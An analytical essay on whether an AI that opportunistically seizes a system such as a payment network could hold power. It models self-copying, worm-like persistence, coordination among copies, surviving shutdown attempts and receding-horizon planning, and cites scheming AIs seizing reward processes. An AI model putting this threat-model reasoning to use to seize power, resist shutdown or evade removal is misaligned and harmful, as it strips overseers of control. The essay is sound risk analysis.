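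A perfectly preserved mind can still change once it starts learning, and error correction doesn't prevent this, because the computer is working correctly. An AI that manages an economy for 50 years has to learn new facts and habits, some of which might shift its values. The institution could often reset its AIs to a state it had already tested. For an important decision, it could start many fresh copies of the original AI, explain the situation to each in a different order, and take a majority vote. Where a job requires long experience, AIs with less exposure to the work could supervise those with more. An AI researcher, for example, might need approval for each new design from copies of itself that had spent much less time thinking about the subject.

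Voting removes only random drift. If a persuasive argument moves every copy in the same direction, a thousand copies will vote for it just as one would. The authors answer that a sufficiently cautious institution could stop its AIs from hearing such arguments. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy, and then technological progress, so that nothing arose that its founders hadn't already considered. They think an institution could probably eliminate any internal drift it wanted to, but they are less sure of this than of the rest, and admit they can't rule out every source of drift.

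The last step is to survive disasters and enemies. Natural disasters are the easier of the two. By one estimate, the risk of one destroying civilisation is about 1 in 10,000 per century, and most of the danger comes from dust that blocks sunlight and kills crops. AIs with nuclear power or a few years of stored energy could survive that.

The institution would rely on surveillance to guard against enemies. If necessary, it could assign an AI to watch every person all the time. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight high-end AI chips, which together probably had at least the processing power of a human brain. A set for each of 8 billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the output of the world economy. But the authors report that the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. The yearly bill would therefore drop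 to nearly $20 trillion after 20 years at the slowest rate, or a little over $2 trillion after ten years at the fastest. They also expect AGI to make the world far richer, and doubt that anyone would need to watch so closely. It might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival power, or leaving for space without permission.

All this depends on strict conditions. AI has to match humans at every task, so that the institution never depends on people who might refuse to work. The institution has to be able to produce AIs that reliably share its goal. It has to start with uncontested military and economic dominance. And it has to want to keep that dominance, even if only as a means to something else.

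An AI that had just seized a payment system would not have such dominance and might not want it. The authors also decline to discuss whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover. They expect that misaligned AIs will probably end up ruling the world if nobody solves the problem of aligning AI with human goals. Humans would then have lost power, but any particular AI might not keep it.

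### Where the foresight goes

The institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe plans far ahead. It stores spare equipment before any disaster, tests its AIs before they go wrong, and watches for weapons that nobody has built yet. In their argument, the institution will keep predicting attacks for the next million years, so the person who seizes power doesn't have to predict any particular one. But that person does have to want the institution to exist.

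This helps an opportunistic AI only if something gives it that wish in time. It could at least build the institution in stages. The paper points out that a dominant actor might at first secure just enough stability to last a few decades, then use those decades to secure more. MacAskill calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". In his example, the leaders of a world government entrench themselves for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on.

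Longer stages add up to permanent power only if each is also safer than the one before. Suppose the leaders have a 90% chance of getting through each stage. They would have a 35% chance of getting through ten, which would keep them in power for more than 10,000 years, but their chance of lasting forever would be zero, as it is with any constant risk. If the chance of failure instead halved with each stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they would have about an 81% chance of never losing power.

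A holder that builds up stability in this way can start with a fairly short planning horizon, but it still needs one, because in the first ten years it has to prepare for the following 20. MacAskill lists better forecasting among the things that would make power more stable, since leaders with advanced AI would be less likely to lose their position through a mistake.

The risk of losing power may also rise before it falls. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that AGI could speed up the social and technological changes that cause wars and shifts of power. If ten years of such events happened in one, a 5% yearly risk would become about 40%. They see this as a reason for human rulers to invest in stability early. A seizer that didn't think to do the same would need luck to stay in power.

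The paper's remark that extreme stability might not take much dedicated effort supports a stronger version of the reply. The world's values might settle by default if people had invented every major technology, no longer died of old age, and could easily give AIs any goal they liked, and if AIs with different goals were all equally good at gaining resources. Nothing would then be left to upset whoever held power, so they could keep it without foresight. The paper calls this plausible but doesn't argue for it at length. Such a world could also be decades away when an opportunistic AI seizes power, and the AI would have to hold on until it arrived.

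### Hanson's objection and Karnofsky's answer

The economist Robin Hanson has long doubted that anyone could keep society from changing, mainly because of competition. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, discusses an early version of this objection in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021). He had claimed that advanced technology might lead to societies that stayed the same for billions of years. He thought it could remove most causes of change in past societies, including the deaths of rulers, generational turnover, and governments' inability to see what is going on. But he agreed that it would not obviously stop one society from attacking another.

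Karnofsky gave three reasons why attacks might stop anyway. If AI greatly accelerates science, a lead of a few months could soon be equivalent to several centuries, and the leader might have no rivals left. The major powers might foresee this, divide up the galaxy and agree not to attack each other. Or settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack. The agreement requires foresight, and each side must either trust the others or be able to enforce the deal. A large lead or easily defended settlements could benefit a holder that had never thought about them. Karnofsky said he was far from confident in any of this.

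In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson argued that immortality gives a holder neither power nor stable values. Firms, cities and nations can live more or less forever, yet their values change a great deal. Software can too, but it "consistently rots". Hanson thought MacAskill's argument required one power to race ahead of everyone else very suddenly, which Hanson considered unlikely. He expected even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time to face competition from aliens in about a billion years.

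The historical evidence on ageing is mixed. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib in 2005, called succession the key to how long totalitarian states last. He argued that such a state has to let its future leaders see the outside world or it will fall behind its rivals, but what they see may destroy their faith in the system. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. If that's right, most dictators lose power for reasons that would also threaten an AI that never aged.

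The point about rot is harder to assess. Software mostly stops working because everything around it changes. An institution that kept resetting its AIs would preserve their values, but it would have to teach them each time about what had changed. It could avoid this by preventing the world from changing, but only if it already had the dominance that Hanson doubts anyone will achieve. So the disagreement is largely about whether one power could become that dominant, which *AGI and Lock-in* assumes has happened.

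If several powers survive, the future is much less settled. A commenter on Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his 2025 paper, asked whether immortal institutions with conflicting values wouldn't simply fight until natural selection decided between them. MacAskill's case for defence-dominance is a partial answer, because institutions that can't conquer one another may coexist indefinitely. Hanson himself has since suggested, in *Dangers of Competent Governance*, that weak government may be a big reason there was so much competition in the past, and that better government could greatly reduce it. He regards this as a danger, but it means competition might decline without anyone racing ahead.

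Even if Hanson is right, humans might not benefit, since power could keep passing from one AI to another. Karnofsky makes a similar point about his own argument, writing that even without any lock-in, this century could be the last chance for humans to influence how a world run by humans becomes one run by something else.

### Harm that outlasts the seizer

An AI can do permanent damage even if it later loses all the power it seized. Suppose it holds the payment system for three days and corrupts the records of who owns what, along with the backups. Engineers then remove it completely and get their computers back, but they can't recover the records, and some of the people who couldn't buy medicine may already have died.

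Permanent damage can also build up over many smaller events. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes an "accumulative" catastrophe, in which rapid advances in AI cause repeated disruptions. Each leaves society less stable and less able to respond to the next, until several systems fail together and never recover. This could happen without anyone seizing power, but a series of brief seizures could have the same effect. If each carried a 2% chance of irreversible harm, 35 of them would together carry about a 51% chance, even if people reversed every seizure within days.

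The critics' argument is therefore less reassuring than it seems. If an AI without foresight cannot hold power for long, people will probably regain control of their institutions, but the AI may have damaged them by then. Like any short-term ruler, an AI that only wants something within the next few days has little reason to preserve the account records.

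## The reply that many copies can defend what was taken

An AI that has just seized a payment system may be unable to make the gain irreversible, and may not want to try. But it might be able to run copies of itself, which are separate instances of the same AI model that can each work independently. With enough copies, perhaps the AI needn't predict where the next attack will come from, because some copy will be there to respond, and others will survive if that one fails.

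A general who takes over a country needs soldiers, officials and informers, and has to keep paying or frightening them so that they don't change sides. An AI that can copy itself needs only suitable computers, an advantage no human usurper has had. Each new copy starts with the skills of the original and, at least in principle, its aims, so the AI doesn't have to recruit or train anyone. If engineers shut down one site, copies in other cities can take over. The copies don't sleep, so they can watch every machine around the clock.

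Copies can also try many plans at once. If each copy has a 5% chance of finding a way around a connection that the engineers have cut, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of 100 copies working independently will succeed, even if none of them plans more than a few hours ahead.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, that AIs no cleverer than people could overpower humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. It takes far more computing power to train an AI than to run it, and whoever trained the first human-level AI would still have the computers afterwards. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 calculations a second. The same computing could then run the AI for

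10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

which is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for one year each. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population, and more than 1,000 times the number of people who work at Intel or Google. It comes to one copy for every 27 people on Earth, so a holder with that many would have to do much less guessing about whom to watch.

The two assumptions come from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates how much computing power human-level AI would need. Karnofsky chose values that fit human-level AI arriving around 2036, and says that a later date would mean more copies. The result depends only on the ratio between the two figures. An AI that needed ten times as much computing power to run would have 30 million copies instead. But the copies could also earn money and rent more computers, which might bring their number into the billions.

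An AI that broke into a payment system would have only that system's machines, which might not be able to run a large AI model. To run as many copies as in Karnofsky's example, it would also have to control the company that trained it, or hijack or rent an enormous amount of computing power elsewhere.

Karnofsky's AIs are also patient. He starts from the premise that they coordinate to overthrow humanity, and says little about how, except that they could email each other. They mostly behave well while they wait for a chance to act together. Since people could attack the few places where most of the servers are, the AIs first obtain property where they can run safely, perhaps through human allies who rent it for them. All this takes strategic foresight. Copying could make an opportunistic takeover last only if having many copies helped the AIs keep power even without that foresight.

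### Replication without a plan

Many copies can defend what was taken, up to a point. Suppose each copy leaves an average of 1.5 surviving copies per period, counting itself if it is still running. If the number each copy leaves follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events, a copy has a 22% chance of leaving none, 33% of leaving one, and 44% of leaving two or more.

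Let *q* be the chance that a line begun by one copy eventually dies out. If the copy leaves *k* copies, all *k* of their lines must die out too, which has probability *q*^*k*. Averaging over the possible values of *k* gives

*q* = e^(−1.5) × (1 + 1.5*q* + (1.5*q*)²/2! + (1.5*q*)³/3! + …) = e^(1.5(*q* − 1)).

The smallest solution, *q* ≈ 0.42, is the one that applies, so a single line has a 58% chance of lasting forever. The probability that ten independent lines all die out is *q*^10, or about 0.00016.

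| Average surviving copies left per period | Chance that one line dies out | Chance that ten independent lines all die out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or fewer | certain | certain |
| 1.1 | 82% | 14% |
| 1.5 | 42% | 0.016% |
| 2 | 20% | about 1 in 8 million |

A new line of copies is most likely to die out early. If each copy leaves an average of 1.5 copies in the next period, the line has a 22% chance of dying out in the first period. As long as it survives, that risk falls to 11% in the second period and 0.2% by the tenth. A claim of permanent power requires a risk that falls this quickly, and here it falls because the surviving copies multiply, without any of them planning for it.

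By the same arithmetic, people trying to remove the copies only have to push the average to 1 or below, not find every copy. If the average starts at 1.5, removing a third of the surviving copies each period is enough. Extinction may still take a long time. At an average of 0.9, a million copies would shrink to about 27 after 100 periods, which is more than eight years if a period is a month.

The average also cannot stay at 1.5 indefinitely. At that rate, one copy would on average become more than 600 million after 50 periods, and the copies would eventually run out of computers to run on. After that, they would last only as long as they could replace their losses.

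### Worms that outlived their makers' control

Computer worms are programs that copy themselves from one machine to another. They have no foresight at all, yet some have lasted for years.

Conficker began spreading among Windows computers in November 2008. Its makers used it to build a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that take commands from whoever controls it. Within months, an industry group cut most of the machines off from the makers, who eventually abandoned the botnet. Six years later, nearly a million machines were still infected, according to *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015). Once infections began to fall, they fell by about 37% a year in the typical country. At that rate, a million infections would take about 30 years to fall to one. National campaigns to help people clean their computers had no visible effect.

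The Conficker worm couldn't forecast anything, but it lasted partly because its makers had planned ahead. They had written it to turn off Windows updates and block security websites, which made it harder to remove.

The Mozi botnet, which infects devices such as home routers, has persisted even though a typical copy loses its device within a day. In late 2023, somebody sent out an update meant to remove it from every infected device. Nearly two years later, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, in *MoZombie*, still found an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day, similar to what other researchers had measured in 2019 and 2022. They saw no new versions of the program and no new commands, so nobody seems to be maintaining it. Half of the infections lasted less than about ten and a half hours, but the copies keep finding vulnerable devices about as fast as they lose them. Another botnet,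 Hajime, can't survive a restart, so it infects the device again, according to *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023).

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype worm run by a language model. The researchers tested it on an isolated network of 33 machines set up with common security weaknesses. In 15 seven-day runs without human direction, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, and the longest chain of copies reached seven generations. Older worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop them by patching a few flaws. The prototype chooses an attack to suit each machine, so a single patch would not stop it.

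The worm's copies also benefited from working in parallel. In *Import AI 467*, Clark quotes a passage from the paper about machines that resist one copy and then face new attempts by others, each reasoning from scratch. Still, more than a third of the machines had no copy on them after a week. The worm may have needed more time, or its copies may have kept failing in the same ways.

The prototype is better evidence about spreading than about defending what was taken. The researchers deliberately left out features that would make it hard to detect or remove, and they never released it. In a plain-language overview, Guan and colleagues add that it took about five days to reach half the network, slower than older worms, and that even basic barriers between parts of the network would have substantially limited its spread.

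### Events that hit every copy at once

The figure of 0.00016 for ten lines assumes that they survive or fail independently. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each month of a single event that destroys every copy, such as a patch for a flaw they all depend on or a power cut at the only site where they run. The chance of lasting ten years is then at most 0.99^120, or about 30%, however many copies there are.

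In 2017, the WannaCry worm spread very fast and locked up computers around the world until a researcher registered a web domain named in its code. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) recounts that the domain turned out to work as a kill switch, and the infections halted. Having many copies did not protect the worm, because every copy contained the same switch.

Some later copies of WannaCry escaped its kill switch. In August 2018, a variant infected more than 10,000 computers at the chipmaker TSMC. According to *Ransomware* (2022), the company had kept its internal network off the internet for security. After an infected device brought the worm inside, the worm couldn't reach the domain that would have stopped it.

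Sality, a botnet that had been active since at least 2003, was vulnerable because its copies were connected. They passed commands to one another, so there was no central server to shut down, and this protected the botnet for years. But every copy relied on the same kind of list of other machines to contact. On August 31, 2026, the security company CrowdStrike fed false entries into those lists, and the copies lost touch with one another and with their operator, as The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* describes.

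Copies that run a payment system have to stay in contact, which is a serious problem for a holder of power. Copies that cut themselves off may survive an attack that destroys the others, but they can't do much together. If they stay connected, an attack can spread among them. Contact may also come to depend on a few machines. In the Mozi botnet, 71% of the other infected devices had at some point listed at least one of the same 83 long-lived devices as a contact. Mohammed and colleagues think removing such devices could badly damage the network.

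Copies of one AI model also share its weaknesses. If a forged message fools one copy, it will probably fool others in the same position. The 100 copies trying to get around the cut connection had a 99.4% chance of success only because their attempts were independent. If they all overlook the same solution, the other 99 attempts add nothing to the first. The holder could avoid this by using several different AI models, but it would again have to wonder whether its helpers shared its aims.

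Karnofsky suggests that the AIs could split up across many sites, some of them hidden. This would help against raids and power cuts, though much less against a flaw in the model. The AIs would also have to spread out before the attack. Short-sighted copies might do this anyway if they wanted more computers for their current tasks, but the sites they chose would be hard to find only by luck.

### Surviving without ruling

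Sality lasted for 23 years, which would be a long time for a dictator to hold power, but it gave its operator no power to govern. CrowdStrike estimates that over roughly the last eight of those years, the operator stole at least $150,000 by redirecting cryptocurrency payments. That is about enough for one person to live on frugally, although other schemes may have brought in more. CrowdStrike cut the copies off from the operator in one operation. More than 15,000 computers were still infected at that point, and they still have to be cleaned.

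Conficker's makers also got little out of having so many machines. They used the botnet to sell fake antivirus software to nearly a million people, but never for anything on the scale that security experts feared. The journalist Mark Bowden, whom Bekker (2019) quotes in *Bekker's Blog*, thinks Conficker spread so widely and drew so much attention that it became "too hot to use". If so, making more copies reduced its owners' power.

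Worms also survive partly because few people care. Owners of computers infected with Sality typically didn't know about the infection, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. Asghari and colleagues suspect that some internet providers ignored Conficker because its makers could no longer use it. An AI that controlled a country's payments would be its government's top priority. The worms therefore show that copies can persist under weak pressure, but they are poor evidence that copies could hold something valuable.

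Surviving copies would still matter to an AI that was willing to seize power again. Suppose engineers remove it from the payment system, but copies remain on 10,000 forgotten machines. The copies would not need a plan for returning, as long as they kept looking for a way in. People would control the payment system most of the time but could never be sure of keeping it.

### When copies disagree

Copying produces a loyal workforce only if the copies have the same goal. They start out identical but soon receive different instructions and encounter different events. One copy may be working to process payments faster while another works to reduce the electricity bill, and both may need the same computers.

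Copies can be rivals even if their goals are worded identically. Two politicians may both want to be president, but only one can succeed. Likewise, if each copy wants *its own* task to get a high score, a thousand copies have a thousand different goals. They may help each other while they face a common obstacle, as hundreds of OpenAI's agents did in July, and stop once it is gone. To stay loyal, they would need a goal that refers to the same outcome whichever copy has it, such as keeping a particular payment system running.

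Disagreements among the copies would make it harder to find allies, because anyone who makes a deal with one copy has to worry about the rest. Suppose 1,000 copies could break a promise to the central bank, and each has a 0.1% chance of doing so in a given month. The chance that at least one does is 63%.

Similarity might help copies to trust one another, though. Suppose a copy plays a single round of the earlier prisoner's dilemma against another copy, with the same payoffs (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for betraying, 5 for a lone betrayer), and there is a probability *p* that they make the same choice, whichever it is. If it cooperates, it can expect 3*p*. If it betrays, it can expect *p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p*. Cooperation is at least as good when 3*p* ≥ 5 − 4*p*, so the condition is

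*p* ≥ 5/7 ≈ 0.71.

This condition has no discount factor, so copies that reason this way could cooperate without caring about the future at all. That would remove one of the critics' main reasons for thinking that a holder must be patient.

But philosophers disagree about whether this is good reasoning. A copy's choice is evidence of what the other will do but doesn't cause it, and betrayal gives the copy a better outcome whatever the other does. An AI that cared only about the effects of its choice would therefore betray its copy, and its copy would betray it too. Even for an AI that accepts the reasoning, *p* may drop below 0.71 as the copies' experiences diverge. Similar copies are also likely to betray the group at the same time, since whatever persuades one may persuade the others.

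### Whether coordination needs a long plan

Copies could work together by following simple local rules, without a shared plan or forecast. Each might restart any neighbour that stops responding, and move to a spare machine when its own comes under attack. Such rules could keep the payment system's computers running through many separate attacks, much as Mozi keeps replacing the devices it loses.

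Rules that tell copies to act when another copy stops responding or someone attacks a machine would not help if engineers moved every bank onto a second payment system, because neither would happen. With enough copies on watch, one might well notice the orders for new servers. But the others would have to believe its warning, even though people could be sending false ones. They would also have to agree on what to do, or one copy might offer the central bank a deal while another threatened it. And they would have to leave their own tasks to deal with a loss that was still months away.

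The copies could let one copy decide for all of them. This would settle disputes quickly, but it would give their opponents a single target, and if that copy made a mistake, all the others would act on it. Voting would be safer against random errors. But if the original never cared about next year, voting would not give the copies a reason to care, and neither would the resets that an institution might use to keep its AIs' values from drifting.

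Copies can coordinate even if only some of them are far-sighted, and they can make the plan after the seizure. A hundred copies out of a million could spend all their time on next year's threats, provided that the rest acted on their advice. Forecasting would then take only 0.01% of the workforce, but acting on the forecasts could require much larger sacrifices. The copies might have to give up computers they were using, or keep a promise to an ally when breaking it would benefit them more today. Copies that care only about this week won't make those sacrifices, however many of them there are. But they would have a reason to fight off an attack that had already begun, because it would interrupt what they were doing.

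## The reply that reacting to threats as they appear is enough

Even AI copies that care only about this week will fight off an attack that has already begun. On another view, they never need to do more than that. An AI keeps control of a payment system for ten years by keeping control of it each day. It has to stay competent throughout, since one bad day could end its control, but it never needs a ten-year plan.

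### Looking a short way ahead, again and again

Engineers control many machines this way. In receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control, a controller measures the current situation, works out the best series of actions for a short period ahead, and carries out only the first one. Then it measures again and makes a new plan. A self-driving car might make a new five-second plan ten times a second. It never plans its steering for the whole journey, but each plan takes account of what has just happened.

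Engineers began using the method in the 1970s in chemical plants, which changed slowly enough for the computers of the time to keep up. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) write that it often performs almost exactly as well as a controller that plans for an unlimited future.

Some mathematical results help explain why. *Online Optimal Control with Linear Dynamics and Predictions* (Li, Chen and Li, 2019) compares controllers that look a limited way ahead with the best possible result in hindsight. It studies linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes, and assumes accurate forecasts. The loss from looking only a short way ahead shrinks exponentially as the controller looks further. If each extra step halved the loss, ten extra steps would cut it to about a thousandth. *Perturbation-based Regret Analysis of Predictive Control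 in Linear Time Varying Systems* (2021) adds that the look-ahead a controller needs grows only with the logarithm of its running time. A controller running for a million steps instead of a thousand needs to look only about twice as far ahead.

Looking further ahead can even do harm when forecasts are poor. *Empirical Study of Dynamic Regret in Online Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports tests in which ten steps of look-ahead were too few. But with the largest forecasting errors, 20 steps worked best, and results tended to get worse from 30 steps to 100. These results are averages of only five runs, but they fit Barak and Edelman's view that long-range planning gains little in a chaotic world.

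These systems tolerate mistakes, though. In the 2021 analysis, the effects of a disturbance fade with time, so a controller can recover. None of this work includes an opponent trying to make the controller fail.

### How far ahead is far enough

A holder of power that works this way has to see each threat before the last moment at which it can stop it. Suppose that a threat will do its damage at time *D*, and that the holder can stop it only until time *C*. A holder that looks ahead by *H* takes no account of the damage until time *D* − *H*. If it then needs time *R* to respond, it succeeds only if *D* − *H* + *R* ≤ *C*, which means that

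*H* ≥ (*D* − *C*) + *R*.

It must also be able to detect the threat in time, since looking ahead is no help against something well hidden.

Suppose engineers are about to shut down the AI's payment system, and their preparations become visible a day before the shutdown. Escape remains possible right up to the shutdown, but the AI needs two hours to move to other machines. *D* and *C* are then the same, so it has to look only two hours ahead. If it looks a day ahead, it has 22 hours to spare.

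Suppose that a rival force takes three years to build, and the AI can stop it only in the first year, before the force can defend itself. An AI that looks one year ahead would not act until two years had passed, which is a year too late. To stop the force in time, it would have to look two years ahead, even if it could respond instantly. With only a one-year horizon, it may have known about the force from the first day and ignored it because the damage lay outside its planning period.

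The AI loses because its last chance to act comes two years before the damage. If it could still stop the force a week before the attack, it would need to look ahead only a week, plus its response time, even though the force took three years to build.

Gammelli and colleagues describe a car with the same problem. It approaches an obstacle at high speed, and because its controller doesn't look far enough ahead, it brakes too late, and from then on every plan ends in a crash. Roboticists call such situations inevitable collision states. Ruling them out completely would require reasoning about an infinite future, according to *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022). In that paper's tests of an autonomous vehicle, making it look much further ahead eliminated all collisions, but the backup safety controller then took over much more often. A holder of power would probably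 have a similar difficulty, because the further ahead it looks, the more things look like threats, and acting against them all makes new enemies.

Robots can get by with short plans if every plan ends in a safe stop. In *Bridging the Gap Between Safety and Real-Time Performance in Receding-Horizon Trajectory Design* (2018), a robot that can't find a new plan finishes the old one by braking. A holder of power has no such safe stop, because its opponents keep acting when it does nothing. The closest equivalent would be a position that nobody could attack, and an AI that had reached one would hardly need to react to anything.

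### Positions that look safe but are not

Viability theory, which the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin set out in a 1991 book, addresses the general form of this problem, in which a system has to stay within certain limits. The *viability kernel* is the set of starting positions from which at least one course of action keeps the system within its limits forever. A position outside the kernel may be within the limits today, but every path from it eventually leaves them.

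*Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) applies the theory to a lake and the farms beside it. The lake must not become too polluted, and the farms must stay in business. In some situations the lake is clean enough and the farms are doing well, but even the strictest controls can't keep both that way.

The payment system could be in such a position too. Suppose some banks have left it for a rival system. The number that have left doubles every year, because banks want to use the system other banks use, but the AI can win back up to ten a year. Once more than 100 have left, the AI no longer controls the country's payments in any useful sense.

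If *x* banks have left, the lowest number the AI can achieve a year later is 2*x* − 10. This is no higher than *x* only if *x* is 10 or less, so the kernel runs from 0 to 10. If 11 banks have left, the lowest totals the AI can achieve in the following years are 12, 14, 18, 26, 42, 74 and 138. It will lose within seven years, even though it starts 89 banks below the limit.

Winning back banks takes a lot of effort, so suppose the AI does it only when its current plan requires it. It plans one year ahead. When six banks have left, it expects 12 the next year, far below 100, so it does nothing. It also does nothing at 12, 24 and 48. At 96 it makes its greatest effort, but a year later 182 banks have left. It could have prevented this only in the first year, when winning back two banks would have kept it inside the kernel.

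| How long the AI has to last | Most banks that can have left at the start |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 55 |
| 2 years | 32 |
| 3 years | 21 |
| 5 years | 12 |
| 6 years | 11 |
| 7 years, or forever | 10 |

*Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) uses a sequence like this to approximate the kernel from above. The positions from which a system can last for *k* years always include the whole kernel. They usually also include some doomed positions, which drop out as *k* grows. So an AI that looks only a few years ahead may think it is safe when it is not, but with accurate forecasts it won't think it is doomed when it is safe.

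Even looking seven years ahead would not be enough for an AI that did as little as possible. With six banks gone, it would win back one, leaving it with 11, because from there it could last the remaining six years of its plan. A year later it would look seven years ahead again and find that no plan worked. It would need to look eight years ahead. *Feasibility Enhancement of Constrained Receding Horizon Control Using Generalized Control Barrier Function* (2021) describes an engineering controller with this kind of problem, which finds a workable plan at two steps in a row and then none at the third. Looking less far ahead makes a controller more aggressive, and so more likely to run out of workable plans.

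But a simple rule can replace most of the look-ahead. An AI that never let more than ten banks leave could hold the payment system forever while looking only one year ahead. Gammelli and colleagues explain that engineers do much the same when they require each short plan to end in a region they already understand, or add a penalty for ending badly that represents everything after the plan. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) uses the kernel to ensure that each of a race car's short plans ends where another plan is available.

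I expect reacting to threats to be the most promising route for a short-sighted AI, which might pick up rules such as "keep rivals small" from its training without thinking years ahead. But somebody still has to find the right rule. The engineers did their long-range thinking before the car reached the track, and a rule about banks would not help against a rival force. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay saw a similar difficulty for humans who use short-term AI in a cyberwar. Each step may be a short-term task, but it is hard to specify the AI's goal for each one.

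An impatient AI may also give too little weight to the end of its plans. *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (Perez, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) gives extra weight to the last part of each plan instead of using a fixed rule about where plans must end. Increasing that weight enlarges the set of starting positions from which the paper can prove that the controller never gets stuck. An AI that discounts the future gives the end of its plan less weight than the beginning, so it couldn't rely on this proof, though it might still succeed.

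Sometimes even perfect foresight would not let the holder keep power. *The method of characteristics revisited* includes the case of an empty kernel, in which no position is safe forever and there is a limit to how long anyone could last. If the AI's situation were like that, a brilliant planner would also lose the payment system, but later than an AI that only reacted to threats.

### Opponents who choose slow threats

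Unlike the lake pollution in the farmers' case, human opponents could adapt to how far ahead an AI plans. If they learned that it looked only one year ahead, they would have good reason to build a force that takes three years to assemble.

If five serious threats arise at random each year, and one in 100 is too slow for the AI to take into account in time, the AI has about a 60% chance of facing no slow threats in ten years. But if its opponents choose their methods to exploit its planning horizon, it will face only slow ones. They could discover the horizon by starting several projects with different completion dates and watching which ones the AI attacks.

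Viability theory has a stricter standard for such situations, called the robust kernel. *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model* (2017) defines it as the set of positions from which a single strategy works in every scenario under consideration. If the AI's opponents could sometimes make the number of departed banks triple in a year, the AI would have to be ready for 3*x* − 10, and the largest safe number would fall from ten to five.

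But exploiting a short-sighted opponent can take a lot of calculation. *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) studies a fully rational player whose opponent looks only a limited number of moves ahead, in games like poker, where players can't see everything. The best way to exploit the opponent can be easy or hard to compute, depending on details such as whether the opponent has hidden information and how it chooses between moves it considers equally good. People fighting an AI would also have to guess how it judges its own position.

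They would also have to keep a project going for three years. Another commenter on the essay by Barak and Edelman doubted that societies respond to AI dangers so persistently. Even if an AI tried to take over the world, failed and killed many people, the commenter thought it plausible that there would be only a few days of headlines, some political squabbling and a fix for the specific faults. A country would probably try harder if an AI still controlled its payments, because it would be reminded of the problem every day. Some slow threats, such as worn-out chips or a failing power supply, don't depend on anyone's persistence.

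### Long-term power as a side effect

So far the AI has wanted to keep the payment system, at least for the next year. It might also keep power without that aim. Commenters on the forum LessWrong discussed this possibility under *Training-time schemers vs behavioral schemers*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research. The essay defines a "behavioral schemer" as an AI that eventually takes substantial action *intended* to gain long-term power over its developers.

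One reader raised a fictional scenario in which machines destroy sensors, seize data centres, and stop or kill anyone who would intervene, so that the news looks perfect forever. The machines seemed to this reader to want long-term power. The essay's author weakly expected that their aims were fairly short-term, such as protecting themselves for now. Such machines would not bother with a plan that would lock in their power in ten years but give them none until then. The reader then agreed that seeking short-term power for short-term goals "can lead to long-term power as a side effect".

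A concession in a comment thread is weak evidence, but the reasoning is sound as far as it goes. A shopkeeper who never thinks beyond this week's takings may still have the shop 40 years later, because each week they wanted to keep it.

The goal does have to keep recurring, as the shopkeeper's does. An AI whose only goal is to finish a ten-minute coding task has no reason to keep power once the task is done. But other short-term goals do recur. In *Why focus on schemers in particular?*, Carlsmith thinks that AIs that want only the reward for their current stretch of training will plausibly try to seize control of the process that gives out rewards. If new stretches kept starting, each would give the AI the same reason to keep that control.

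The side effect doesn't extend to the rival force. A shopkeeper who thinks only about this week will fight off a burglar but won't start negotiating over a lease that runs out in two years.

### Foresight after the seizure

An AI could also seize power while short-sighted and become far-sighted later. If people don't dare to switch off the payment system for a month, the AI has a month to think. In that time, a thousand copies working around the clock would do more than 80 years of work. They could still deal with any threat if it wasn't too late to act, including the three-year force.

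Or the AI could build a better planner. A participant in another LessWrong discussion, *What is the basis for a belief in power-seeking?*, imagines a "lazy" AI with the goal that there should be 32 paperclips. It could presumably build another AI that worked tirelessly to make reaching that goal more likely. The participant compares this to someone in debt who can't concentrate well enough to keep a desk job and decides to take Adderall, a drug for attention disorders.

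The new planner might not be loyal. An AI that builds a more capable AI has the same alignment problem that people have. If it fails to solve that problem, the planner may take the payment system for itself, which would end the first AI's power without returning any to humans.

Human allies could supply foresight too. A company that profits from the AI's control of payments may want that control to last for decades, and can watch for rival forces for the AI. The AI would not need to care about the distant future, as long as following the company's advice required little sacrifice now. But the company would have reason to doubt the AI's promises if the AI valued the future too little to sustain an alliance. The company might also end up in charge, since it would be making all the important decisions.

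The critics can reply that a short-sighted AI has no motive to acquire foresight. Suppose it could spend a tenth of its computing power this year on a planner whose advice would first be useful in two years. If the AI cares only about the next year, that would be a waste. It even has a reason to resist becoming more patient, because a more patient version of itself would use this year's resources to benefit later years. Unlike the debtor who takes Adderall, who already wants to be out of debt, the AI doesn't yet want to control anything two years from now.

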